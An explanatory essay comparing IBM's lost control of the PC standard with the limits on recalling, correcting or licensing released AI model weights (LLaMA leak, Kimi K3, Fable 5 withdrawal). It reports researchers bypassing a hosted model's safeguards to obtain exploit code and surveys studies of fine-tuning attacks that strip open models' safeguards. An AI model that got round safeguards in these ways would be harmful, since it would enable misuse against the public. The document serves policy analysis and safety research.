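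The PS/2 sold well, although Langlois writes that buyers avoided it "in droves". By September 1988, IBM said it had sold more than 2 million PS/2s and called the line the fastest-selling in its history. But by IBM's own count, only about half of those machines had the new Micro Channel bus. For the bus to become a standard, other manufacturers also had to adopt it, and most of them refused.

### Nine rivals back a different bus

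In the summer of 1988, Compaq and several other manufacturers began discussing a bus that would be as fast as the Micro Channel but still accept the old cards. IBM tried to break up the group. According to Every's *The Man Who Beat IBM*, William Lowe, who was again running IBM's PC business, called Rod Canion of Compaq on 9 September. Lowe offered Compaq exceptional access to IBM's new technology if Canion would cancel the announcement planned for the following week.

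Compaq, AST, Hewlett-Packard, Tandy, Wyse, Zenith Data Systems, Olivetti, NEC and Epson went ahead with the announcement and launched the Extended Industry Standard Architecture, or EISA. More than 50 other companies endorsed it, including Intel and Microsoft. An EISA slot would take either a new 32-bit card or one made for the AT, so a customer could replace the computer and keep the cards.

The first EISA machines were not due until late 1989, and some analysts expected companies to put off buying computers until then. But after the announcement, customers could expect to keep using their old cards and still move to a faster machine later. On the same day, IBM unveiled the PS/2 Model 30-286, which worked with the AT bus. One analyst took this as an admission that IBM had been wrong to drop compatibility.

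In Haigh's account, the PC/AT design that IBM had abandoned became the basis of an informal standard, which kept changing and which no single company controlled. Langlois says that EISA quickly became the standard for personal computers, but this probably overstates its importance. Bresnahan and colleagues consider the contest between EISA and the Micro Channel largely symbolic, because within a few years PC makers were adopting PCI, a newer bus sponsored by Intel. EISA mattered mostly because it showed that the rest of the industry could plan its next step without IBM.

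The clone makers eventually copied the parts of the PS/2 that customers liked, such as its 3.5-inch disk drives and its new keyboard and mouse connectors, but ignored its overall design.

### What IBM's patents did and did not secure

Rivals could use a clean room to get around IBM's BIOS copyright, but not its Micro Channel patents. They needed IBM's agreement to use the patented features, and IBM could charge for it. Dataquest described EISA as a natural result of IBM's "outrageous licensing fees".

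IBM's patents on the Micro Channel let it charge rivals for copying the new design, but gave it no control over the AT bus, which clone makers were already using and which suited most customers. Manufacturers could stay with the AT bus, and a high fee for the Micro Channel gave them another reason to do so.

IBM had been through something similar with its mainframes. The System/360, announced in 1964, consisted of separate units such as processors and disk drives, and other companies began selling units that plugged into it. Baldwin, an economist at Harvard Business School, explains that the connections between the units were too simple to patent. IBM could sue the other companies only after they had started selling. The courts eventually decided most of the issues in IBM's favour, but by then the companies were well established and IBM's customers expected to be able to mix equipment from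 different makers.

In both cases IBM tried to restrict a design after customers and suppliers had come to depend on its openness. An AI developer that releases one model's weights and keeps the next model closed faces a similar difficulty, because customers can keep using the released one. The difficulty is smaller when the old version goes out of date quickly. The AT bus was good enough for most people for years, but a year-old AI model may be far behind the newest.

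### How Microsoft and Intel gained control

In the economics of platforms, a bottleneck is a part that everyone needs and few can supply. In *Design Rules, Volume 2*, Baldwin (2024) defines a "strategic bottleneck" more strictly, as a component that is essential to some part of a system, has no equivalent, and belongs to a profit-seeking company. In an earlier draft of one chapter, Baldwin (2022) argues that controlling such a component is the key to making money from any large technical system. A company can lose the advantage if rivals reverse-engineer the component, replace it with something else or find a way around it.

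All of these happened to IBM, as a comparison of the PC's main parts shows.

| Part | Did a PC need it? | Could other companies supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| BIOS | Yes | Yes; from 1984 Phoenix licensed one to any manufacturer |
| AT expansion bus | Yes, to accept existing cards | Yes; manufacturers could build it from standard parts |
| Micro Channel bus | No | Only with a licence from IBM |
| Operating system | Yes | Not easily; PC programs needed MS-DOS, and later Windows, or a very close imitation |
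| Processor | Yes | Only a few chip makers could produce a compatible one |

PCs needed two of IBM's parts, but other companies could supply them. IBM could protect a third part, but PCs did not need it. Microsoft and Intel had parts that were both necessary and hard to replace, though Intel's were easier to replace than Microsoft's because AMD and a few others made compatible chips.

IBM tried to regain control of the operating system by working with Microsoft on OS/2, a successor to DOS. The partnership broke down, and Microsoft put its effort into Windows, which competed directly with OS/2. Bresnahan and colleagues say Windows became the industry standard in the early 1990s. They also note that Microsoft went along with the PC's open arrangements throughout the 1980s and began to dictate terms only after Windows had become the standard, whereas IBM acted as if it controlled the standard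 when it had already lost the means to do so.

Microsoft kept its own standards proprietary, including Windows, just as IBM had with the Micro Channel. But it pressed for open standards in the parts other companies made, such as the computers themselves. This suited Microsoft, because cheaper hardware meant more customers for its software. *The Global Political Economy of Wintelism*, whose title combines Windows and Intel, describes the two companies' products as rules that any new PC maker had to accept.

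Buyers gained in the meantime. Many manufacturers sold machines that did the same job, so they had to keep their prices close to their costs. A customer who disliked IBM's prices or delays could buy from Compaq or dozens of others and keep using the same programs.

The competition also made it harder to improve the PC's basic design. In *Intel And Microsoft*, a report in the computer magazine *Byte*, Halfhill (1995) complained that this design had hardly changed for a decade. Halfhill thought nobody had been strong enough to take over IBM's role. Even the largest clone makers could not get the rest of the industry to follow them, and their profits were too thin to pay for the research. Intel and Microsoft were stepping in partly because they earned enough to do so. Intel also expected better PCs to help it sell more processors.

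### Open design, internal conflict or antitrust?

Langlois attributes IBM's failure to its own structure and strategy. IBM had built the PC from parts that others could supply, and it was badly suited to running a business whose technology it did not own. He thinks a strong brand and efficient operations might have kept IBM on top even after it lost the bottlenecks. Dell later became a leading PC maker that way, without owning the operating system or the processor.

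Bresnahan and colleagues argue that the PC succeeded because a nearly independent division had adopted the open methods of the personal computer industry, and that IBM then took that independence away. In their account, the PC division had to share IBM's reputation and its access to corporate customers with the mainframe division, and the two divisions needed to use them differently. They reject the common view that IBM's mistake was to buy the key parts from outsiders.

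The PCjr, a home computer announced in 1983, exposed the conflict over IBM's reputation. It had a poor keyboard, cost too much for a home machine and was not fully compatible with the PC. Its sales might have satisfied a small company, but IBM had to write off a large stock of unsold machines. Later, the PC/AT's only hard disk supplier had quality problems. Mainframe customers paid IBM's high prices largely because they trusted its equipment to work, so IBM's other divisions saw these failures as a threat to their own business.

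The dispute over customers was about commissions. IBM's own sales force sold PCs to large companies, while the retailers Sears and ComputerLand sold them to smaller ones. The salespeople earned no commission when a retailer made the sale, and they were used to being IBM's only contact with a customer.

Senior management settled these disputes by bringing the PC division back under normal control. In 1983 the division lost its direct line to the chief executive, and Don Estridge began spending several days a week at headquarters getting approval for decisions. In January 1985 another division took over sales to dealers. IBM soon made Estridge vice president for manufacturing. The journalist Robert X. Cringely, in *Chapter Seven* of his history of the industry, describes this as a job with little to do, because each IBM division ran its own factories. Lowe returned to run PCs, and 200 senior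 staff moved from Florida to offices near headquarters.

After that, new PCs had to go through IBM's usual rounds of consultation. They were reliable but expensive, and they came out later than competitors' machines. The dates fit this explanation well. IBM had completed the reorganisation by mid-1985, Compaq released a 386 PC before IBM did in 1986, and in 1987 IBM introduced the Micro Channel, whose design served its mainframe business. In *Chapter Fourteen* of the same history, Cringely also dates IBM's loss of control to after 1984.

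The internal conflict is a good explanation of why IBM made these mistakes, but it explains less well why they did so much damage. IBM's mainframes were also expensive and slow to change, yet customers who had invested in them could not easily leave. PC customers could easily switch to clones because they ran the same software. The PS/2 cannot have started the decline, since clones were already outselling IBM's machines in the compatible market the year before it appeared.

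An independent PC division would probably have sold more computers, and might have brought out a 386 machine on time, but it probably could not have kept control of the standard. Compaq was very well run and had no mainframe business to protect, yet according to Halfhill it could not make the industry follow it either. The open design seems to have prevented any PC maker from controlling the standard for long, while IBM's internal conflict seems to have determined how quickly IBM fell behind. Langlois relies on Bresnahan and colleagues to explain the Micro Channel, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear.

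The legal scholar Tim Wu gives more weight to antitrust law. The US government sued IBM in January 1969 for monopolising the computer market and dropped the case in January 1982. As Langlois summarises Wu's argument, fear of prosecution kept IBM from taking over the personal computer industry, particularly from seizing control of the operating system and the processor.

Langlois replies that IBM launched the PC just as it was winning the case. This is one of his weaker points, because IBM chose its suppliers in 1980 and 1981, while the case was still going on. Thomas Watson Jr., who ran IBM when the suit began, recalled that the case came to "color everything we did". Antitrust pressure had also affected an earlier decision. In 1968 IBM announced that it would change its practice of bundling software with its computers, and an engineer involved in that decision later wrote that IBM wanted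 both to compete better and to avoid a lawsuit.

Langlois argues more convincingly that IBM had no wish to control Microsoft or Intel because it did not expect the PC to matter enough. In late 1982 it bought 12 percent of Intel for $250 million because it worried that its supplier might fail. The one-year deadline also explains why IBM chose outside parts, without any appeal to fear of antitrust action. And by 1987 IBM was openly trying to take control of the standard, so fear of prosecution can hardly explain how that attempt ended.

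Wu's argument is hard to rule out entirely. IBM's top management committee left few written records of why it approved the PC, and a company that feared a lawsuit would have had good reason not to record that fear. On the available evidence, antitrust may have made IBM more relaxed about sharing the business in 1980, but it does little to explain the losses after 1985.

### Would a closed PC have become the standard?

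In the early 1980s most personal computers could not run each other's software. By the end of the decade compatible PCs had replaced nearly all of them, except for a few such as the Apple IIs in schools and the Macintoshes in design offices. *The IBM PC, Part 1* attributes this to the PC's openness. IBM's name was also much of the reason, since it persuaded companies to buy personal computers and software firms to write for them. Would the name have been enough without the open design?

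IBM had little time to develop a closed PC. Bresnahan and colleagues argue that a new standard for business computers was possible only for a short period around 1980, when Apple and others were preparing machines for the same customers. Some observers thought developing a PC by IBM's usual methods would have taken two or three years. A closed PC might have arrived in 1983, with fewer programs and expansion cards, after another design had become established.

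Outside companies were also wary of IBM. The owner of CP/M worried that IBM would learn his company's secrets, and the maker of WordStar, the leading word processor, did not want IBM to set a standard that might compete with its own. Both products were IBM's first choices, but it had to launch the PC with substitutes. If IBM had also kept the PC's workings secret, other software companies would have had more reason to stay away.

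Two of IBM's later products offer some evidence of how a closed PC might have fared, though other factors also affected their results. The PCjr was only partly compatible with the PC and failed, but it was also a poor machine for its price. The PS/2 sold in large numbers, but its Micro Channel bus did not become the standard. It had to compete with clones of IBM's own earlier design, which a closed PC in 1981 would not have faced. Apple's Macintosh shows that a company could keep control of a closed computer for decades, though with a small share of the market.

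IBM could also have taken a middle course between a closed PC and the one it built. It could have published the details of the slots and the BIOS, as it did, but paid Microsoft for exclusive rights to DOS. Other companies could then have made cards and software while IBM kept control of a part that clones needed. It is unclear whether Microsoft would have agreed, or at what price. The advantage might not have lasted, because DOS had itself begun as an imitation of CP/M, and a rival could have tried to imitate DOS. Still, an imitation would have taken time and might not have run every program, so IBM would have had a stronger position than it got from the BIOS alone.

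## Can released weights be recalled?

When IBM tried to win back control of the PC, its opponents were manufacturers it could identify, and they needed factories to keep making PCs. A developer that regrets releasing a model has to deal with everyone who has downloaded the weights. It can take its own copy offline, but the other copies keep working, and it has no list of who holds them.

### The LLaMA leak

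Meta did not mean to give its first LLaMA model to the public. It announced LLaMA in February 2023 as a tool for researchers and, CyberScoop reported, approved applicants case by case. But approved researchers received the weights themselves, not just access to a model on Meta's computers.

On a Friday in early March, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Copies spread through torrents, in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so a company can't stop the sharing by having the file removed from a central server. Someone even asked Meta to add the torrent link to its public page for LLaMA's code.

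In June, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. They complained that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", and thought Meta's vetting had been minimal (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*).

Better vetting would probably only have delayed the leak, because one careless or defiant recipient is enough to cause one. If 1,000 researchers each independently had a 1-in-200 chance of passing the file on, the chance that none of them would do so is 0.995^1000, or less than 1 percent. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for the public to download.

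### How a released model spreads

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, planned the release of Kimi K3's weights. It launched K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, so for eleven days it could still have decided to withhold them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, ranked the model behind only the strongest closed models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

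K3's weights appeared on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, at midnight UTC on 27 July, according to the cloud company Spheron. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced the same day that vLLM, a free program for running models, supported K3. Moonshot had contributed some of the code. A day later, the cloud company Hyperstack was running K3 on its own machines.

The simplest thing people do with released weights is mirror them, which means putting up another copy. At least one other Hugging Face user hosts the K3 weights under a separate account, along with Moonshot AI's own description of the model. If Moonshot deleted its page, new users could still download K3 from that account.

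Others make the model smaller through quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a small set of values so that it can be stored in fewer bits. This usually makes the model less accurate, since four bits allow only sixteen values and two bits allow four. On 14 August NVIDIA (2026) published its own version of K3 in a four-bit format designed for its chips. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, from another outside group, goes down to 2.5 bits per weight, at which the model would take up about 875 gigabytes, a little over half its original size. The group asks for donations towards storage, which it calls expensive.

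Even that is far too big for a laptop. Ferrari (2026) notes in *The best AI you can own is Chinese* that personal devices get smaller models derived from the big ones, often through distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs.

Fine-tuning also began at once. On the day of the release, LMSYS (2026), a group that develops free software for running models, reported that it had trained K3 for another twelve hours and that the model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems had risen from 43.3 to 76.7 percent. The starting score is surprisingly low for such a strong model, so the test conditions may have lowered it. The run is therefore better evidence of how soon outsiders could retrain K3 than of how much they could improve it.

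Developers can also merge models that share an architecture, for example by averaging their weights. The merged model has more than one parent, and its maker can publish it under any name. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that public sites host millions of models, many of them altered versions of a fairly small number of originals. Each round of copying and alteration makes it harder to tell where a model came from and who is responsible for it.

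Ferrari says that no one tracks this descent. The American company Thinking Machines has disclosed that it used Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 in training its own model, Inkling. Deleting every copy of K2.5 would not remove whatever Inkling learned from it.

### What it costs to copy and to run a model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Downloading them over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over three hours.

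The real files are somewhat larger. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) gives a measured total of 1,560,936,091,448 bytes, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, also reports 1.56 terabytes. That is just under 4.5 bits per weight, because K3's number format, MXFP4, adds a shared scaling factor for each block of weights and some parts of the model use more than four bits per weight. The download takes about three and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second. Hyperstack, with faster connections, copied the model to four machines at once in about 32 minutes.

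Anyone who downloads these four-bit files has the full model, which fits on a single 2-terabyte drive. According to the *Kimi K3* model card, published with the weights, Moonshot AI trained K3 to work at this precision from the start of fine-tuning. Compaq spent nine months reproducing the 8 kilobytes of IBM's BIOS, while a K3 user can copy about 190 million times as much data in an afternoon.

Running the model is harder because it needs so much memory. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. For each token, or piece of text, the software picks 16 of the 896 experts in a layer. It therefore uses only about 104 billion weights per token, which greatly reduces the amount of calculation. But the next token may need different experts, so to run at a useful speed, the model needs all 1.56 terabytes of weights in the fast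 memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic.

*Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans, a company that hosts K3, gives the amount of memory in Nvidia's recent machines. Hyperstack measured an older type of machine.

| Machines | Accelerators | Total memory | Left after loading K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with B200 chips | 8 | 1.54 TB | None; the weights do not fit |
| One with B300 chips | 8 | 2.30 TB | 0.74 TB |
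| Two with B200 chips | 16 | 3.07 TB | 1.51 TB |
| Four with H100 chips | 32 | 2.72 TB | 1.16 TB |

The remaining memory holds, among other things, the model's record of each conversation in progress. Nineteen H100s have enough memory to store the weights, but Hyperstack's software splits every layer evenly among the chips, and K3's dimensions allow only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 equal shares. Sixteen H100s are too few, so the software needs 32. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to serve many users efficiently.

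Hyperstack paid $64 an hour for its 32 chips, a discounted rate for machines that the cloud provider can take back at any time. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* lists rents of $1.73 to $2.60 an hour for each B200, or $28 to $42 an hour for sixteen. Running sixteen all year would cost roughly $240,000 to $365,000.

At those prices, most individuals can't afford to run K3 permanently, but renting sixteen B200s for six hours costs at most $250. A company can also share the machines among many customers, and SemiAnalysis puts the cost on busy B200s at 12 to 18 cents per million tokens. The hardware therefore limits how many people run K3 themselves much more than it limits how many can use it. Because K3 needs this hardware, a government might still apply controls to hosting companies and chip suppliers.

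### What a host can do and a releaser cannot

In June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had to withdraw two hosted models at a few hours' notice, both of which it had released on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of trusted partners working on computer security.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control directive covering two of its models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could have the models.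 Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government had acted on a report from Amazon. Its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complied with the order but objected that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

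Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company fixed the problem by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers it flags as dangerous. The classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier in place for all users.

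Moonshot could do little of this with K3 after 27 July.

| Action | Anthropic, with Fable 5 | Moonshot, with the released K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Keeps customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards | Sees only what happens on its own service |
| Refuse users | Can close one account or all of them | Can turn away its own customers, who can go to another host or run K3 themselves |
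| Correct a fault | Can change the model or its safeguards for everyone at once | Can publish a new version and hope that people adopt it |
| Withdraw the model | Took Fable 5 offline for 19 days | Can close its own service and delete its own files |

When Moonshot launched K3, it warned that the model could make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf if instructions were unclear. A host could keep adjusting such a model until the problem went away, but Moonshot advised users to write stricter instructions. It has since produced a successor, K3.1 Pro, but Spheron lists that model at the same 1.56 terabytes, so anyone replacing K3 with it has to do another full download. Tse and colleagues worry that flaws in a popular open model can persist in many products built on it, because nobody can make the builders update.

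Releasing a model's weights makes it harder to label AI-generated material reliably. A host can add a hidden mark to everything its model produces, which helps others recognise fake pictures or automated propaganda. Someone who runs the weights privately can leave out that mark, and further training can remove one that the developer built into the model.

A host's control has drawbacks for its customers. Businesses that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight because of a dispute they had no part in. Third parties can also obtain the records a host keeps. Ferrari cites a January 2026 order from a federal judge in New York that made OpenAI give twenty million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations suing it. A company running K3 on its own machines doesn't need Moonshot's permission, and its conversations never reach Moonshot's servers. For such users, the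 developer's inability to recall the weights is a reason to choose an open-weight model.

Withdrawing one hosted model also does nothing about similar abilities elsewhere. Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to several other models, and Kimi K2.7, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 was not unusually dangerous, and the comparison covered only the flaws in that report. Even so, the government could switch off Fable 5 with a letter to one company, but it had no similar way to withdraw the copies of K2.7.

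### Safeguards meant to survive release

A developer cannot repair a released model for everyone, so it would help if the safeguards were hard to remove, but at present they are not. Most models learn to refuse dangerous requests through fine-tuning near the end of their training, and further fine-tuning can undo this. Toh and Jain, who oppose releasing the weights of the most capable models, cite experiments in which removing the safeguards cost at most a few hundred dollars in computing.

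Much of that evidence comes from Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights, and K3 is forty times larger. Tse and colleagues expect that mostly well-resourced groups will deliberately tamper with the largest models, because of the hardware and skill required. But once one group succeeds, it can share the altered copy. Safeguards can also weaken by accident when a company fine-tunes a model on harmless data. Tests of the original model therefore give little assurance about the versions people use.

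In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the beginning, using biological weapons as their test case. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents in the training data, then a classifier to choose which of these to remove. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch to compare those trained on the filtered data with one trained on all of it.

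The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects than the unfiltered models did, and performed about as well on unrelated ones. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models showed substantial resistance to this training, more than ten times that of models whose safeguards were added after the main training.

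This result is promising, but it has limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied along with the question, for instance by a search tool. The models tested were also about 400 times smaller than K3, and a larger model might work out more of what the filter had removed. Filtering seems best suited to dangers that depend on specialised facts. It would be much harder to remove the ability to attack computers without also making the model a worse programmer. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it cannot help with models already released.

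Another approach is to train a model to resist tampering. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model to remove its safeguards. After each simulation, they adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. They reported that the safeguards held through hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning.

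Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that modest changes to the attack could defeat the protection. They warned that such safeguards can easily look more durable than they are. The designers can test only the attacks they think of, while an attacker with the weights can keep trying new ones for years. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to block the technique that Amazon had found, but if someone breaks the safeguards of a released model, the developer can strengthen only the next one.

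Developers therefore have to rely mostly on testing before release. Tse and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety for open models than for hosted ones, so that a lower level of dangerous ability would trigger concern. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers should also state exactly which attackers they have in mind, since a model that barely helps a trained team might greatly help a beginner. Even careful tests may miss something. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

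## Does the law give a developer any hold over released weights?

Like released weights, the BIOS was easy to copy, since IBM had printed the whole program in its manual. Compaq went to the trouble of writing its own version only because copyright barred it from copying IBM's.

The law therefore also affects how freely a rival can use someone else's weights, and it is much less settled for weights than it was for the BIOS by the time IBM went after Eagle.

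### Does copyright cover weights?

American copyright requires a human author. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office issued guidance on text and pictures made with AI. It compared a user's prompt to "instructions to a commissioned artist" and said it would not register material when the machine, not the user, had worked out the details. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, apply the same reasoning to training. A developer chooses the data and the method, but an automatic process sets the billions of weights, and nobody decides that a particular one should be 0.1 rather than 1.2. The analogy is reasonable, though the guidance covered what models produce, not the models themselves.

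Developers make many choices, such as which data to keep, which algorithm to use and when to stop training. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether these choices are enough to give them authorship of the weights.

*Apple v. Franklin* also helps the developers. The ruling protected machine code, which hardly anyone can read. Someone who downloads a model copies it whole, as Franklin copied Apple's programs. Weights would probably pass Judge Sloviter's test of whether a different program could do the same job, because a second training run, starting from different random numbers, would produce a different file with much the same abilities.

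Henderson and Lemley reply that machine code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not translated from any such text. They add that copyright does not protect a procedure or method of operation, and that weights are close to a pure procedure. Their point about authorship seems stronger, since machine code is also functional and copyright still protects it. If a court accepted the developer's choices as authorship, copying a weights file would be much like what Franklin did. Otherwise, the developer would have no copyright, regardless of how much it had spent on training.

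A developer could try claiming the weights as a compilation of its training data. It would have to show some creativity in selecting the data, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that taking nearly everything on the public internet qualifies. The argument would also be awkward for companies that authors and publishers are suing, because in those cases the companies say that their models do not normally contain copies of their training data.

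Copyright is more likely to protect the short program that runs the weights than the weights themselves, but that gives the developer little control because other people's software, such as vLLM, can run the same weights.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that courts have still set no settled precedent on whether copyright covers weights. The answer may differ in other countries. The European Union gives database makers a separate right that rewards investment, and Sousa e Silva (2024) asks in *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* whether weights could qualify. Britain has a special rule protecting some computer-generated works, but a report described by AIMultiple proposes abolishing it.

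A Chinese court has ruled on copied weights. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained a model on its artists' hand-drawn pictures to turn users' photos and videos into cartoon characters. It accused another company, Yiruike, of using the same model in a rival app, B612. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court found the two models' architecture and internal data highly similar, and Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences.

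On 31 March 2025 the court upheld a judgment for Douyin under unfair competition law rather than copyright law, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). The court relied on Douyin's investment in the model and the commercial advantage Douyin had gained, so it did not need to identify an author. But Douyin had never offered the model for download. A developer that had invited the public to copy its weights would find it harder to call the copying unfair.

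### Trade secrets and patents

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable care to keep confidential. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists trade secrecy as the form of protection for weights. It protects the weights of a hosted model, but a developer that posts weights for anyone to download gives up the secret, as IBM did when it published its BIOS listing.

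The developer can still keep its training data and methods secret, and it has a legal reason to do so as well as a competitive one. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Untangling AI Openness* that documenting the data also gives copyright owners a guide to suing the developer.

If weights leak, the developer could sue whoever broke a promise of confidentiality, and probably any company that knowingly used the stolen files. The developer's case weakens as the files spread, because it becomes harder to argue that files on thousands of strangers' computers are still a secret.

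Patents do not depend on secrecy or on anyone's agreement. According to Chambers' guide, eligible systems and methods can be patented, which could include a way of training or running a model. A patent would not cover the weights themselves, but weights work only in the architecture they were trained in, so a patent on a step that architecture requires would be hard to avoid. Similarly, rivals could not build a Micro Channel computer without IBM's patents. The developer would still have to find the infringers, and may already have given them permission by releasing the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which covers the contributors' relevant patents.

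### What the licences allow

A copyright licence is permission to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid. Most open-weight developers use standard software licences. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 307 (61 percent) had permissive licences. Of these, 223 used Apache 2.0 and 63 used MIT.

Both licences let people copy, change and sell the material. The MIT licence requires little more than passing on the copyright notice and the licence text. A company that builds a business on such a model owes the developer no fee and does not have to share its improvements.

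Other developers write their own terms. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, describes open-weight licences as increasingly customised. Meta's Llama licences, the best-known example, require the very largest companies to ask for permission. Since Llama 3.1, they have also required anyone who releases a model built on Llama to begin its name with "Llama". The Llama 4 terms, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, prohibit uses including spam, fake reviews and passing off the model's output as human work. They also deny some users the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A commenter on the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* complained that this excluded Europeans.

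If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence and require the user to delete the model. ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, an analysis of the Llama 3 version, warns that this could seriously disrupt a company that has built the model into its products.

Some developers release models under a permissive licence but also publish a list of prohibited uses, which may have no legal force as a result. The Chinese company Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19 percent of the 500, but it releases most of them under Apache 2.0 and does not mention the policy in their documentation. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for a separate ban on particular uses, because it grants broad rights and its list of conditions is complete. If Alibaba complained about a prohibited use, the user could reasonably reply that the licence allows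 it.

### Who can a developer hold to its terms?

If copyright doesn't cover weights, nobody needs a copyright licence to use them, and the developer has to rely on contract. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls contract drafting the last real line of defence for weights. That may be true of a private deal between two companies, but it is much less true of a public download, because a contract binds only those who agree to it.

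American courts also disagree about whether a contract can forbid copying that copyright law allows. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced the terms that came in the box with a disc of telephone listings. More recently, some courts have held that federal copyright law overrides contracts that try to create a private copyright. Henderson and Lemley think a few terms against harmful use might survive such a challenge, but many bans on copying would not.

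A company that downloads Llama from Meta's official page must click to accept the terms. It can also be identified and has money to lose, and its customers may ask what its products contain. Cooley advises businesses to check a model's licence before considering copyright or regulation. Few companies want to pay for a lawsuit to settle whether such terms are valid, so even a doubtful condition can influence them. Meta's rule for the largest companies is especially easy to police, because there are very few of them and Meta knows who they are.

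Someone who gets the same file from another user's page may never have seen the terms. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. Even when a page links to the terms, American courts tend to doubt that a link alone binds a visitor who had no real notice of them. If someone runs the model at home under a false name, the developer is unlikely to learn what they do with it. Use restrictions are therefore weakest against the fraudsters and harassers they are mainly meant to stop.

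In late 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use, although people broke them constantly. Stability AI's licence for Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, forbids using it to harass or exploit others, yet people have used such models to make sexual images of others without their consent. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney, not a developer, sued the owners of websites that used altered open models for this purpose.

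After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown requests under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that lets a copyright owner ask a website to remove an unlawful copy. Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and some of the people who had posted them contested the requests. An owner who wants to keep contested material offline generally has to sue, and Meta would then have risked a ruling that it had no copyright in the weights.

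Meta seems to have had more success with Heretic, a small free-software project. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that a firm acting for Meta sent the project a legal notice, though the article summarises a Reddit post and may not have every detail right. Heretic then removed its altered Llama models from every site it controlled, and announced plans for extra mirrors and for ways to keep its other models available without depending on a single host. Meta got the files taken down without proving anything in court, but it could not remove the copies that people had already downloaded.

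Companies can break even permissive licences. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports that in March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten deleted the MIT licence file from DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model. If the report is accurate, Rakuten broke one of the licence's few rules, but it could have complied by putting the file back. The licence allowed it to build on the model and sell the result.

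### Which copier is in Eagle's position?

How much a developer can do about a copy depends on how the weights got out.

| | Permissive licence | Licence with conditions | Leaked or stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Everyone who keeps the required notices | Everyone who meets the conditions | Nobody |
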